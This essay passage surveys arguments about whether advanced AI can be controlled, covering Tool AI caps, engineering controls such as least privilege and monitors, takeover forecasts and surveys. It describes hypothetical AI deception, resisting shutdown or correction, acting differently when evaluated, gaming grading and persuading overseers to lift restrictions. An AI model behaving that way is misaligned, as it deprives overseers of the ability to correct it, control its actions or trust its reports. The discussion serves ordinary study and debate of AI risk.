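Aguirre thinks some advanced AI can be controlled. His earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A chess program is superhuman but can only play chess. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but acts only when a user prompts it, and a driverless taxi works alone but only drives. None of these has all three properties to a high degree.

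The reasoning in *Keep the Future Human* is mostly about predictability. A narrow system's scope and kinds of behaviour are predictable, even if its results are surprising. Few people can foresee a chess program's next move, but everyone knows it will be a chess move. With a general system, according to the essay, the scope, behaviour and results can all be unpredictable. For example, GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it acquired many abilities they neither predicted nor intended.

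Aguirre therefore wants governments to prevent systems from combining all three properties and to encourage "Tool AI", which has at most two of them at a dangerous level. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run a model, and would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three. Aguirre considers the caps enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips.

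The essay's claim about tools is more qualified than its slogan. It calls them manageable only "(probably, in principle)" and only if engineers make them as controllable as their abilities require. That caution is justified, because Knight's router did enormous damage although it was neither general nor intelligent. The boundary between tools and autonomous systems is also easy to cross, because autonomy depends largely on deployment. Anyone who turns a capable chatbot into an agent gives it much of the autonomy it lacked. Limits on developers would do little about this unless they also applied to deployers and people who run open-weight models.

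### Whether trial and error will continue to work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit whose memo cites Grok as evidence that developers have very limited control of AI, has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the memo's point about trial and error in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers normally learn from failures, but can practise only on AI that is too weak to take over. The engineers' methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to take over, because nobody could try again if they failed.

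Trial and error worked when OpenAI reversed the over-flattering update to GPT-4o because users could see the fault, the harm was limited enough for people to recover and try again, and OpenAI had the power to restore the old version. A superintelligence might hide its faults, do irreversible harm, or block attempts to correct it. A good record of withdrawing current models is therefore weak evidence that people could withdraw a far more capable one.

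The memo's evidence has a similar weakness because it concerns models that developers steer poorly but can still switch off. To conclude that developers will lose control of future systems, MIRI must also claim that those systems will be able to stop developers from switching them off.

### The case for ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject that claim for the foreseeable future. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that control depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have vastly more power than their distant ancestors because they have better knowledge and tools, even though their bodies and brains have hardly changed.

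On this account, a loss of control takes two steps. Greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power then escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who worry about superintelligence have largely given up on preventing the first step, and so hope to make very powerful systems well-intentioned. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit how much power people give to AI.

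Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. This comparison is fair as long as the AI those people use serves them. If people need one advanced system to control another, someone still has to make sure that the first is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more dependable systems to oversee more capable ones, which works only if the simpler system can recognise what it should stop.

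Most of their proposed controls come from existing engineering practice. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers:

- Auditors test the agent before the firm adopts it, and again every few months.
- Under the principle of least privilege, the firm gives it access to one bank account and to no personnel records.
- A circuit breaker stops it if it pays out more than $50,000 in an hour.
- A fail-safe leaves payments unsent if the software malfunctions.
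- A monitor alerts an employee to any unusual payment, and a one-day delay allows the firm to cancel mistakes.

An employee does not have to approve every payment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that when one does, the approval usually becomes a formality or the business loses out to a faster, less safe competitor. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

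Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they consider. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would give such a system important powers without first trying it on smaller tasks. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would soon be sent back for repair.

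This is a good reply to the worry about a machine that follows instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the worry about a deceptive machine, which would behave well on the smaller tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect it. In later tests, newer models often suspected that they were being evaluated, which makes good behaviour on smaller tasks harder to interpret.

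They also explicitly limit their optimism, leaving out military AI and making no prediction about what might follow the world they describe. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. But if a system did far outperform people assisted by AI, much of their case for control would no longer apply.

### Replies and common ground

The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that a gradual start makes a technology normal. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical of superintelligence than Narayanan and Kapoor are. Their *AI as Social Technology* (2026) traces the idea to 1990s science fiction. That origin may explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

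Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that both camps pay too much attention to machines that escape control. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies. Even a perfectly obedient system could be catastrophic in the wrong hands, so control, though necessary for safety, would be far from sufficient.

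Narayanan and Kapoor later looked for common ground with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself and escapes human control. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two groups agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They also agree that AI will remain a normal technology until a much stronger form of general AI arrives, and that this stronger AI would not be normal if developers deployed it soon. Their remaining disagreements are largely about whether and when it will arrive, and whether people will keep AI away from critical systems.

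In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and four others published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Kokotajlo told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare and solve problems.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out the other side's current position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than capability will. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience to shocks the most neglected. They also observe that many AI executives and their fiercest critics both assume superintelligence would sweep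 aside every institution in its way.

### Does capability outrun control?

Aguirre expects each gain in capability to make a system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods of control to improve too, partly with AI's help. The most useful evidence would come from repeating the same tests on successive generations of models, with each model trying as hard as it can to get past the controls. If a fixed set of permissions and monitors stopped 99% of attempts by one generation, 95% by the next and 80% by the one after, capability would be growing faster than control. If monitors that improved along with the models kept the rate steady, control would be keeping up.

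Existing tests of agents show no such clear trend, and few of them measured whether an agent could defeat a well-designed outside barrier.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for control because a system that could talk its overseers into anything would not need to break through a technical barrier. Earlier experiments test this prediction poorly because they asked people only to change an opinion or to give up a £20 bonus to charity. A better test would be to offer overseers a substantial reward for keeping a restriction in place and see whether the AI could persuade them to lift it.

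The pace of automated AI research also matters, because it determines how much time people have to improve their controls. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the AI agents' papers. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If those models write acceptable papers, that would count against the team's view of the pace, though not necessarily against its view of control.

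### Does competition wear down the limits?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on organisations using the available controls. A firm may choose not to if others bear most of the cost of its errors. Suppose reviewing each task an agent performs takes a person five minutes and costs $5, and the review prevents an error that would otherwise occur once in 1,000 tasks. If an error costs $50,000, each review saves $50 on average and is worth paying for. But if the firm bears only 5% of the cost of an error and the public bears the rest, each review saves the firm just $2.50, which is less than the $5 it spends. A firm that skips the reviews will then have lower costs than its more careful competitors.

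Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem but regard it as an old one. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all raced to cut safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They contrast Waymo, which has been cautious and successful, with Cruise and Uber, whose driverless projects had worse safety practices and failed. California's freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 is a later example of a regulator enforcing a limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that neither the market nor regulators did as well with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a given harm.

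Liability also cannot fully deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than everything it owns, because the company could not pay the damages. Narayanan and Kapoor would address this by preventing any single company or system from becoming important enough to cause such a catastrophe, but a race to build the most capable AI may produce companies that important.

Researchers could test the two views by recording what access companies give their agents each year and comparing it with how reliably those agents behave. Aguirre's view would gain support if access kept growing after serious incidents, or if firms with strict limits lost customers to firms without them. Anthropic's growing willingness to give its agents wide access is an early warning, but the company also made the agents safer in the meantime, so the change alone does not prove that competition led it to loosen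 its limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if insurers, courts and regulators reliably penalised careless deployers.

### Can narrow tools replace general systems?

Aguirre argues that people could get almost everything they want from AI without building autonomous general systems. If so, they would give up little by avoiding the most dangerous combination. But if he is wrong, a ban would mean giving up large benefits, and companies and countries would have strong reasons to break it.

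Narayanan and Kapoor provide evidence on both sides, although they were making a different point. They describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, in which each step reduces the work needed to get a computer to do something new. A general language model can translate texts with little extra programming, which gives businesses a reason to prefer it to a dozen separate tools. But general methods have not removed the need for specialised development where mistakes have serious consequences. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, and a social media recommender may still need about a million lines of code around its general learning methods.

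To compare narrow tools fairly with a general agent, researchers would give the same work, such as designing a drug or running a warehouse, to the agent and to a set of narrow tools directed by humans. They would compare the results, the money and human time spent, and the number of serious errors. Narrow tools might do as well as the agent in drug design, where each stage has a clear task, but much worse as a personal assistant, whose usefulness depends on handling whatever comes up. The answer will therefore probably vary with the type of work.

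The two sides' policies also conflict. Restricting advanced AI to a few supervised developers might help contain a superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor fear that it would concentrate power and leave society less resilient. Wider access to open models would spread power more evenly, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore prioritize measures that help in either case, such as early warning systems, better incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

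### Surveys and forecasts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and co-authors, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those they contacted. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

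Other respondents answered a version that asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean about 19%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the outcome cannot be more likely to happen this way than to happen at all. Mentioning control probably made the danger easier to imagine. A change of wording doubled the median, so the difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean much.

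Neither question measures the chance of losing control itself, because respondents might have expected people to lose control and then recover it, or to lose it without permanent harm. The survey is also more than three years old, and many of the researchers would presumably answer differently now.

The estimates depend even more on which experts are asked. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The institute later had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss the subject for eight weeks. Afterwards the worried group still put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The groups differed more about the long run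 than about the next few years, so even good short-term evidence may take a long time to bring their estimates closer.

Some individual warnings are much more urgent. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, he had put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He attached no number to "high" in the new warning, so it is hard to say how far his estimate has moved, but events can prove the warning right or wrong by November 2029.

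Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on any of these figures. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There are no past cases of losing control to a superintelligence and no agreed model of it, so each figure is a personal judgement.

They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. They call a risk speculative when research might show that it is really zero. But a speculative risk is not necessarily small, and research might also have shown that the asteroid was going to hit.
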